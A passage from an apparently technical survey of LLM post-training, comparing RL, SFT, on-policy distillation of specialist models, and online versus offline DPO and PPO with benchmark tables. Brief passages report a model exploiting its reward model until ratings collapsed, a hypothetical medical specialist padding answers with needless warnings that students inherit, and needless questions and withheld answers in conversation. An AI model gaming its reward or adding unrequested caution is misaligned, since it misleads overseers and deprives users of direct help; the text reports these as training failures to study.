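In Olmo 3 Instruct, a more recent model, RL greatly improved competition mathematics but little else. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter version scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after RL, so RL supplied about 70 per cent of the gain after SFT. The programming score rose less, from 35.4 to 49.6 with DPO and then to 54.7 with RL. During RL, the AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8 and the safety score barely changed (88.9 to 89.5).

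Ai2 also made RL-Zero by applying RL to the Olmo 3 base model without SFT. It is mainly useful as a test bed, because Ai2 publishes its pretraining data and researchers can check whether the base model had already seen a problem or a similar solution. Outsiders can't do this for DeepSeek-V3-Base. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied RL without SFT to base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. It used only about 8,000 mathematics problems, but the models also improved on tests of instruction following and general knowledge.

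### Whether RL generalises better than imitation

If RL teaches a method while SFT teaches only a set of answers, RL should hold up better when the task changes. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested this with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. The directions were compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Two further tests kept the rules but changed the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

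A first round of SFT produced a shared starting checkpoint. From there, one copy continued with SFT and another with PPO, using equal amounts of compute. These are the results on the changed tasks, in per cent:

| Change at test time | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
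| New direction words, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every score and further SFT lowered them all. The title overstates RL's improvement, because the RL model still failed about 85 per cent of the time with new card values. SFT's collapse under new direction words is also partly due to the experiment's design, since every training answer used compass words and nothing in training encouraged the use of any others.

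RL's advantage also depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after a program reported its errors. RL raised the score on new card values by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. If filtering works, SFT's weakness comes from how people choose demonstrations, not from imitation itself.

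Chu and colleagues also tried the card game without any SFT, and every run failed. The base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker could extract nothing to reward. They attribute the difference from R1-Zero to the base model. RL also failed to restore performance on one rule when it started from a checkpoint that had been through too much SFT on the other.

### When RL cannot start

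Pass-or-fail RL needs at least one success in a group of attempts. For eight rollouts and a success rate of $p$, the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^8$, which falls quickly as tasks get harder:

| Success rate $p$ | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 64 | Average attempts until the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 1,000 |
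| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 10,000 |

At $p = 0.001$, more than 99 groups in 100 are wasted. Larger groups help, but the first success still takes $1/p$ attempts on average, whatever the group size. R1-Zero started with a much higher success rate, 15.6 per cent on AIME. If every training question had been that hard for it, 93 per cent of its groups of 16 would have contained a correct answer at the start.

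Smaller models may never reach that position. Guo and colleagues first tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that the outcome depends on how often the base model succeeds, which reflects its training as well as its size.

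The remedy depends on why $p$ is so low. If the model can solve the problem but the checker can't extract the answer, a small reward for the right format helps, because some attempts in a group then score higher than others even when all are wrong. A brief SFT stage teaches the format more directly. If the model lacks the skill to solve the problem, a format reward teaches it only the format.

A model that lacks the skill to solve its training problems needs easier problems or help with the hard ones. Suppose a proof has five steps and the model gets each right a quarter of the time. It then completes the whole proof about once in a thousand attempts. If the trainer supplies the first three steps, the success rate rises to 6 per cent, and 40 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. The trainer can withdraw the help as the model improves. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus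 Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods of this kind, as well as one that switches to SFT on the hardest questions.

### Whether RL only makes existing answers more likely

One objection to RL is that it can reward only what the model produces, so it may add no new ability and only raise the frequency of answers the base model could already give. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

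Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5 per cent and the RL model 45. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model scores 99 per cent and the RL model 50. The base model scores higher from 14 attempts onwards. RL has made the model far more reliable but has narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

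Running exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers generate a larger number $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@3 is $1-56/120$, or 53 per cent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and RL-trained models on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23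 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem 64 per cent of the time in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used. They checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In five of the six clear cases on AIME, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. Guessing is less likely to have affected the programming results, because a program must pass a full set of tests. In a sample of programming problems, the RL model failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

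They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, with GRPO on 2,000 problems, and tracked its scores on held-out ones:

| Training | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These numbers support a weaker conclusion than the paper's. After 150 steps, pass@256 had hardly changed on either test, with three of the study's six RL algorithms slightly beating the base model on Omni-MATH and all six doing so on MATH500. The clear losses came later in training. By step 450, at 128 problems per step, the model had seen each training problem about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its data 1.6 times. Narrowing may therefore result partly from repeating a small set of problems.

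Yue and colleagues found a different pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on R1's solutions. It beat its base model at every number of attempts, so imitation had extended the range of problems it could solve. But R1 had gained much of its reasoning ability through RL, and the result doesn't show where a model without a teacher could get new abilities.

The objection matters less for alignment, which mostly requires the model to choose well among answers it can already give. Someone who asks whether it is safe to keep taking ibuprofen gets one answer, not 256, so the relevant measure is how often the model gives the careful one.

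### What longer and broader training could change

Yue and colleagues limited their claim to the RL methods of the time. They left open whether more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, and suggested trying better exploration and tasks with many turns of feedback. Opinion in 2026 is still divided. Verma, who worked with one or a few GPUs, titles a chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can extend a model's reasoning if the training problems follow a suitable curriculum. Zhao and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that RL often improves behaviour a model already shows, but that stronger guidance can enable reasoning the model almost never produced before.

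Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so strictly speaking RL can never produce an answer that the base model could not. Whether RL adds abilities can be tested only with a fixed number of attempts. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in two. With 256 attempts, the base model would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of solving the problem, so the improvement would almost certainly count as a new ability in the test, and a user would see it as one too.

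RL training runs have also grown. The GRPO runs that Yue and colleagues tracked lasted a few hundred steps on a small model and a narrow set of problems, while Beam's RL probably used more processor time than its pretraining. Yue and colleagues give good evidence that short, narrow RL mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model could already reach. But that evidence can't establish a limit for runs thousands of times larger, in which a model that has learned to solve one set of problems can start to succeed occasionally on the next.

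## The case for training specialists and merging them by distillation

An assistant that repairs software, searches the web and answers medical questions needs RL with different rewards and equipment for each job. If one run covers all of them, an update that improves one ability can weaken another. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this the see-saw effect in *MOPD*. Training on one domain after another is also risky, because later stages can undo earlier gains. Developers who hold the fourth view therefore train a separate specialist for each domain and merge them at the end.

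The procedure starts with SFT on a broad set of examples. Copies of the resulting checkpoint then become specialists through separate RL runs, one with answer checkers for mathematics, another with sandboxes for software, and so on. Finally, the SFT checkpoint learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation. The RL runs can run in parallel, each with its own settings, and a crash in one doesn't delay the others.

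### How on-policy distillation works

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, as in online RL.
2. The trainer sends the answer to the specialist for that domain, which acts as the teacher.
3. The teacher reads the answer in one forward pass and, at every position, outputs the probability it would have given to each possible next token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

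The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the positions in the answer. At position $t$ it is

$$D_t=\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Suppose a user asks whether to keep taking ibuprofen, and the student answers in two tokens, "Perfectly safe". To keep the arithmetic short, assume that only two tokens are possible at each position.

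| Token written | Alternative | Student's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfectly" | "Not" | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.75 |
| "safe" | "fine" | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 |

The first value is $0.6\log(0.6/0.1)+0.4\log(0.4/0.9)$. All of the loss comes from the first word, where the answer went wrong, because the teacher and the student give "safe" the same probability after "Perfectly". If training lowers the student's probability of "Perfectly" to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.15, and at 0.1 it reaches zero. GRPO would have given both words the same negative advantage.

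Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) shows the same pattern in a real answer, where the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from those tokens.

A simpler version looks only at the token the student actually wrote and uses the difference in log-probability as its advantage:

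$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This gives −1.79 for "Perfectly" and 0 for "safe". If the student had written "Not", the advantage would have been +0.81. The average advantage of the two possible first words, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.75, which is the negative of the reverse KL. So over many samples, this version pushes the student in the same direction as the full sum. It also fits into existing RL software, because only the advantage changes.

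Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability of writing it, so a token the student almost never writes barely becomes more likely, however strongly the teacher favours it. Developers usually run SFT first because it can introduce words and habits the student lacks.

### Why a signal at every token saves compute

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information about an answer, however long the answer is. Distillation compares the student with the teacher at every token, so the student can learn from a single rollout per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group. The student can also learn from unfinished answers and from problems it never solves.

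Distillation takes more compute per token than GRPO, though. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) count $10N_s$ operations per token for GRPO and $10N_s+2N_t$ for distillation, where $N_s$ and $N_t$ are the sizes of the student and the teacher. A teacher as large as the student adds 20 per cent, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher adds 80 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter student. Distillation can therefore save compute only if it needs fewer tokens.

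The best-known evidence of such a saving is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba. It compares two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which began at 55.0 on AIME 2024:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher with a tenth of the processor time. But the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, a larger Qwen3 model. It shows how little computation a small model needs to learn from an existing strong one, and doesn't address how to build the strong one.

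Thinking Machines Lab obtained a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base. After SFT on 400,000 prompts, the model scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of distillation raised that to 70 per cent. Nobody ran further SFT to reach the same score, but extrapolation suggests it would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation, depending on whether the count includes generating the teacher's answers.

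A second experiment controlled for the teacher's strength. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, whereas RL had needed about 70. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so the team estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. Even training on a single mathematics prompt for 20 updates brought the student roughly to the teacher's level. The team explains that RL spends most of its compute searching for a strategy that works, while distillation only has to copy the strategy RL has found.

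### Why the teacher's origin matters

Liu and colleagues, at Salesforce, tested these savings more widely and found that they depend heavily on the teacher. Their students were mostly Qwen3 base models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When the teacher was a stronger model that someone else had post-trained, distillation generally did worse than GRPO at equal compute. On programming, for example, GRPO reached 46.4 per cent after $0.6\times10^{18}$ operations, while distillation from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model peaked at 36.7 per cent after 76 times as many. Students of these teachers also tended to write longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit.

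GRPO scored higher than distillation on held-out problems that the student never solved and the teacher usually did, the kind on which they had expected distillation to do best. Distillation with an outside teacher beat GRPO only when they cut it to one rollout per prompt, and then only on mathematics.

When a 4-billion-parameter student instead learned from a GRPO-trained version of itself, it matched that teacher's full mathematics score with one-sixth of the compute GRPO had used, or one-fiftieth with one rollout per prompt. Larger GRPO-trained teachers scored higher but produced slightly weaker students.

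A likely reason is that a model's probabilities are most informative about text it might have written itself. In runs with a 4-billion-parameter student, Liu and colleagues found that students came closer to their teachers when the two models agreed from the start on the most likely next tokens. This doesn't fully explain the results. In the Qwen3 report, an outside teacher worked very well on a student that had already imitated teacher outputs. But when Liu and colleagues gave a student SFT on QwQ-32B's solutions and then distilled from QwQ-32B, GRPO still did better than distillation.

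Distilling from one's own RL checkpoints is useful when several checkpoints trained from the same starting model each have a different skill, as they do in the specialist pipeline. For a single domain it makes little sense, because the developer already has the model.

### MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has teachers for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Where no specialist is better than the student, an unchanged copy of the student acts as the teacher. By default, the trainer also adds an RL advantage from an outcome reward, so the student isn't limited to imitating the teachers.

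According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the merged model scored 94.1 on AIME 2025, against 93.9 for the mathematics teacher and 89.3 for the student before merging. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 67.8 to 73.4, against the teacher's 74.2. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it recovered only a third of its teacher's advantage and finished 6.3 points behind. Preference ratings for creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the student was its own teacher for that skill. Using the student as its own teacher evidently doesn't fully protect a skill while distillation from other teachers changes the same weights. The comparison of student and teachers includes no safety score.

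DeepSeek V4 combines more than ten teachers, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, and computes the loss over the whole vocabulary to follow each teacher more exactly. To counter forgetting, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher in areas without a specialist, as *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports. Thinking Machines Lab had shown that this can work. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat lowered its score for following precise instructions from 85 to 79 per cent. Distilling from the original model brought the score back to 83 per cent without losing what the model had learned from the documents.

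Other developers have adopted the arrangement. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve.

### Beam: an agentic expert and an alignment expert

Reflection split Beam's post-training between only two experts. Before the large RL run, a short round of SFT taught the agentic expert formats and tool-call syntax, using filtered answers from an earlier version of the model.

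That run does not fit the see-saw effect well. Reflection trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming for about a quarter of the run, then only on software engineering for a shorter period. Skills outside the subjects being trained held steady in both phases. The BrowseComp score rose from 50.1 to 57.9 before the model had trained on any search tasks. Training on one domain with checkable answers seems to help the others more than it hurts them, at least in a model of this size.

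The alignment expert learned the behaviour people notice in conversation. More than half of its SFT data overlapped with the agentic expert's, which made the later merger faster. RL then trained it on safety, instruction following, faithfulness to documents, factual accuracy and helpfulness. On factual questions, a correct answer scored 1, an admission of ignorance 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. A model with a 40 per cent chance of being right about a drug's maximum dose therefore scores higher on average by saying that it doesn't know.

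In helpfulness training, a reward model compared each answer with one from another model. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks to check that its judges still agreed with them. In the first version of this training, ratings rose early and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the reward.

Some tasks required the model to ask a simulated customer for missing information, and this interfered with its behavior in ordinary conversations, where it began asking needless questions. Reflection reduced the problem by adding penalties for unnecessary follow-up questions and for withholding an answer.

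Reflection started the merged model from the checkpoint that preceded both experts and ran SFT on the experts' combined data plus answers sampled from them. This alone didn't recover the experts' performance, so Reflection then distilled from them, using 512 tasks per step, eight rollouts per task and no outcome reward. The agentic expert supervised mathematics, code and search, while the alignment expert supervised conversation, factual calibration and safety. For instruction following and long documents, the trainer picked one of the two experts at random for each rollout.

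| Benchmark | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| HLE without tools (expert questions) | 36.1 | – | 35.2 |
| τ³ Banking (tool use) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
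| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The merged model kept nearly all of the experts' performance on these tests. Its clearest loss was 3.2 points on DeepSWE, and it beat both experts on the long-document test. People preferred the finished model's answers to those of GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.3 per cent of the time. But it lost part of the alignment expert's gain in refusing harmful requests.

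Reflection also checked for what it calls split-braining, in which a merged model behaves like one teacher or the other depending on how a prompt looks. It tested this by placing hard reasoning problems inside casual conversations. The model still reasoned well, but it sometimes ignored small prompt changes, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger conversational cues before it behaved like the alignment expert. Someone who asks for advice in the middle of a technical task may therefore see less effect from the alignment training than the benchmark scores suggest.

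### Merging by SFT or by combining weights

Microsoft AI merged the specialists behind MAI-Thinking-1 by SFT on their traces (written-out reasoning and answers) instead of by on-policy distillation. This is simpler to run because the teachers can write every trace in advance, developers can remove bad traces before training, and no teacher has to stay in memory while the student trains. But the student practises only in situations its teachers reach, so its training doesn't show it how to recover from an early mistake that no teacher would make.

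Ma and colleagues compared both approaches with several others, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They measured how much of the specialists' improvement over the SFT checkpoint each method kept.

| Method | Share of the specialists' gains |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 94% |
| One RL run over all domains | 88% |
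| Adding the specialists' weight changes together | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| RL on one domain after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

A model trained with SFT on the specialists' answers slightly outperformed the teacher on instruction following, but it recovered only 65 per cent of the gain in software engineering, where episodes are long and early mistakes matter more. Beam's experience supports the same conclusion.

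The ranking may depend on how carefully each method is tuned. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on teachers' answers matched multi-teacher distillation, and merging weights recovered most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines two specialists by solving a least-squares problem for each layer, using a few hundred of the specialists' own answers. The merged model was more accurate on average than either specialist. If such methods also work for ten specialists and long agent tasks, developers could keep the separate RL runs and drop the final training stage.

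Distillation can also fail to pass on some teachers' abilities when the teachers went through different post-training procedures (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026, *No Pain, More Gain*). In their experiments, the outcome depended strongly on the student's starting weights, and a checkpoint's benchmark scores didn't reliably show whether it was a good starting point.

### Merging compared with one long RL run

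Distillation's lead over joint RL in the table above is smaller than it looks. In ordinary benchmark points, the lead is about 0.2 in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. Ma and colleagues also count training samples only in the final stage, which leaves out the RL that produced the teachers.

Liu and colleagues did count all the operations, again with a 4-billion-parameter model. For mathematics and code, training two specialists and merging them took 42.0 per cent fewer operations than one joint GRPO run needed to reach the same score. With instruction following and general knowledge added, the saving was 31.6 per cent. Merging added 5.2 per cent to the operations used to train the specialists in the first case and 8.0 per cent in the second. Joint GRPO never reached the merged model's best score within the compute budget they tested. This is the strongest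 evidence for the arrangement, though the model was small and they measured only capability. The saving also shrank as the number of domains grew, and DeepSeek V4 has more than ten teachers.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, found the opposite with a 27-billion-parameter model. One RL run over office tasks, software repair and terminal work reached a higher average score than three separate specialists, using fewer updates than their three runs combined. They didn't merge the specialists, but a student that only matched its teachers would still have scored lower than the joint model. Their method put every kind of task into every update. When they alternated between tasks instead, tool use broke down and the reward collapsed. Some of the see-saw effect may therefore come from how developers mix the data.

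*MMVistaReason* (2026) reports that distillation beat joint RL by 1 to 1.5 points on image reasoning at two model sizes. Developers' reports on merging specialists by distillation in frontier models include no comparison at equal compute.

The case is easier to make on practical grounds. Reflection's analysis of its alignment training covers 318 post-training runs. The team could not feasibly have repeated Beam's four-week agentic run each time it changed how the model should talk to people.

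### Faults that pass from teacher to student

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low loss always means that the student writes what the teacher would probably have written. But the student also learns the teacher's faults. If a medical specialist model has learned to pad every answer with warnings because its reward model scored them highly, the student will learn the padding too, and the loss will fall as it does so. Beam and Motif 3 use no outcome reward in the merger, so nothing at that stage would discourage the padding. MiMo-V2-Flash's additional reward could help, but only if it doesn't share the flaw that the teacher exploited in its reward model.

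The specialists also get their skills from SFT and RL, so they have the same weaknesses as those methods. A mathematics specialist still needs problems that it can sometimes solve, and a conversational one still depends on a learned reward. But separate training makes faults easier to trace and repair. A developer who finds the padding before release can retrain the medical specialist alone and repeat the merger. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the merger took less than a tenth of the compute spent on the specialists.

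## Whether training on fresh samples from the current model makes the difference

Defenders of offline and online training disagree most sharply about whether the answers in the training data must come from the current model. The offline side argues that a learned reward model is trained only on the stored comparisons, so its scores for new answers can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lacked. DPO and KL-penalised RL also have the same best solution under the assumptions given earlier. Defenders of offline training therefore expect fresh samples to add computation but little benefit, and any gap in results should close once both methods have good data, a large enough model and careful tuning.

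Proponents of online training predict that a gap will remain despite all of that. A model changes as it trains, so stored answers gradually stop resembling what it writes, and training on them stops correcting the model's own mistakes. On this view, offline training should improve as its data get closer to what the current model writes.

The argument from information doesn't apply to verifiable rewards, because a checker provides new information about every new answer. Learned rewards are the harder case, and most of the early experiments used them.

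### Changing only the source of the answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test at Google DeepMind. They used four public sets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled every stored pair in place of human labellers.

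The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter model on those pairs. The online runs first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label new pairs that the current model wrote during training. Both used IPO, a loss related to DPO that moves the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit.

A model that has moved far from its SFT checkpoint has had more chance both to improve and to exploit errors in the labels. The team therefore compared models at equal KL divergence from that checkpoint. In both online and offline training, the win rate against a fixed opponent first rose with distance and then fell. At equal distance, online training generally won more often, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tuning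 can't explain the lead, since the team tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs. But the team did not control for compute.

The team then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more kinds of answer | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
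| The stored answers are too weak | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online model | Win rate stayed low |
| Offline models are poor judges of answers | Compare accuracy at ranking pairs with win rate | Little relation between the two |
| The loss is at fault | Train only on the better answer in each pair | Gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The models are too small | Repeat with 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

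The clearest evidence comes from shuffling the saved pairs. In their original order, the pairs reproduce the online run exactly, so shuffling changes only when the model sees each pair. Light shuffling did not lower the win rate, but heavy shuffling did. The answers apparently need to come from a recent version of the model, but not necessarily the latest one.

The test of data quality supports the same conclusion. The finished online model produced far better answers than any offline-trained model, yet training on pairs of those answers improved the offline model little. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT checkpoint where training began. Olmo 3 is a partial counterexample, because its DPO stage raised capability scores using pairs generated entirely by two Qwen3 models. But Olmo 3 had already been trained on reasoning from QwQ-32B, which is related to the Qwen3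 models, so their answers may have been closer to its own than they appear.

Offline training also made models better at classifying pairs than at writing. Offline models learned to rank 60 to 70 per cent of the stored pairs correctly. Online models stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, but they wrote better answers. Likelihood displacement, described earlier, is one way an offline model can get better at ranking pairs without writing better answers.

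The DPO formula suggests another reason fresh samples may help. It weights each pair by $1-\sigma(u_w-u_l)$, where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The weight is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and about 0.05 when the preferred answer's reward is 3 points higher, so stored pairs lose influence as the model learns them. Tang and colleagues found that even online models could not rank their own new answers better than chance, so fresh pairs would keep most of their influence.

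### DPO against PPO in 2024

Two other studies from 2024 compared complete methods. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If both answers were safe, they marked the more helpful one as preferred; otherwise, they marked the safer one. Evaluation models not used in training scored the results. Helpfulness scores are relative to the model that the dataset's creators released.

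| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Then DPO on stored pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Extra SFT on safe answers, then DPO on stored pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own answers, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
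| Round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO without the extra SFT | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the extra SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Some of DPO's initial weakness came from the mismatch between the model and the stored answers, since SFT on safe answers from the same dataset raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. Filtering the stored pairs then improved safety more than one round of fresh samples did, and a second round of fresh samples matched PPO on safety. But only PPO was both very safe and helpful. Leaving out only the pairs of two unsafe answers raised DPO's helpfulness above that of PPO without the extra SFT, but about a fifth of DPO's answers were still unsafe. Leaving out the pairs of two safe answers as well removed every comparison based on helpfulness, and the helpfulness score fell sharply. A model that refused every request would score 100 per cent on safety, so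 the safety rate has to be read alongside the helpfulness score.

In competitive programming, DPO did poorly even with fresh samples. With Code Llama 34B on the CodeContests benchmark, SFT alone solved 15.2 per cent of the test problems and PPO solved 22.4 per cent. DPO solved none when trained on stored programs and 3.2 per cent when trained on the model's own programs. Software tests supplied the labels, so poor judging is unlikely to explain DPO's low scores. On APPS, a second programming benchmark, the model often failed to write any correct program, so Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, which made those pairs partly off-policy. Outside data can still be necessary because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it can show a model behaviour that the model does not yet reliably produce.

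PPO needed careful tuning to reach these results. On the easiest APPS problems, a basic version with a batch size of 64 lowered the score from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Normalising advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4 per cent. Comparisons with a poorly tuned PPO can make offline training look better than it is.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a broader study, found a much smaller gap. It used Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and five preference datasets. The same preference pairs were used for DPO and for training PPO's reward model.

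| Category | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | 2.9 |
| Safety | 2.3 |
| Reasoning | 1.3 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| All categories | 0.7 |

PPO's safety lead comes almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data. Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, perhaps because the site's volunteers often preferred toxic answers. On the other four datasets, the two methods differed by less than a point, and DPO was slightly ahead on average. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. DPO's overall score was 6.3 points higher with the best of the five datasets than with the worst.

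PPO uses fresh samples, but it also has a different loss from DPO and adds a critic and a separate reward model. Neither study can therefore show how much of the difference in results comes from the samples alone.

### How often the samples need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied the age of the samples directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline, semi-online and fully online DPO, changing how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the answers. They also trained it with fully online GRPO.

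For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. DPO paired a randomly chosen correct answer with an incorrect one and skipped a problem if the answers were all right or all wrong. The scores are percentages of problems solved, averaged over 50 attempts:

| Training | Copy refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
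| Semi-online DPO | every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO improved Math500 scores a little over half as much as online DPO. Replacing the copy of the model that generates the answers with the current model every 100 updates was enough to get the rest of the improvement. With 64 problems in each batch, each copy generated answers to 6,400 problems before it was replaced.

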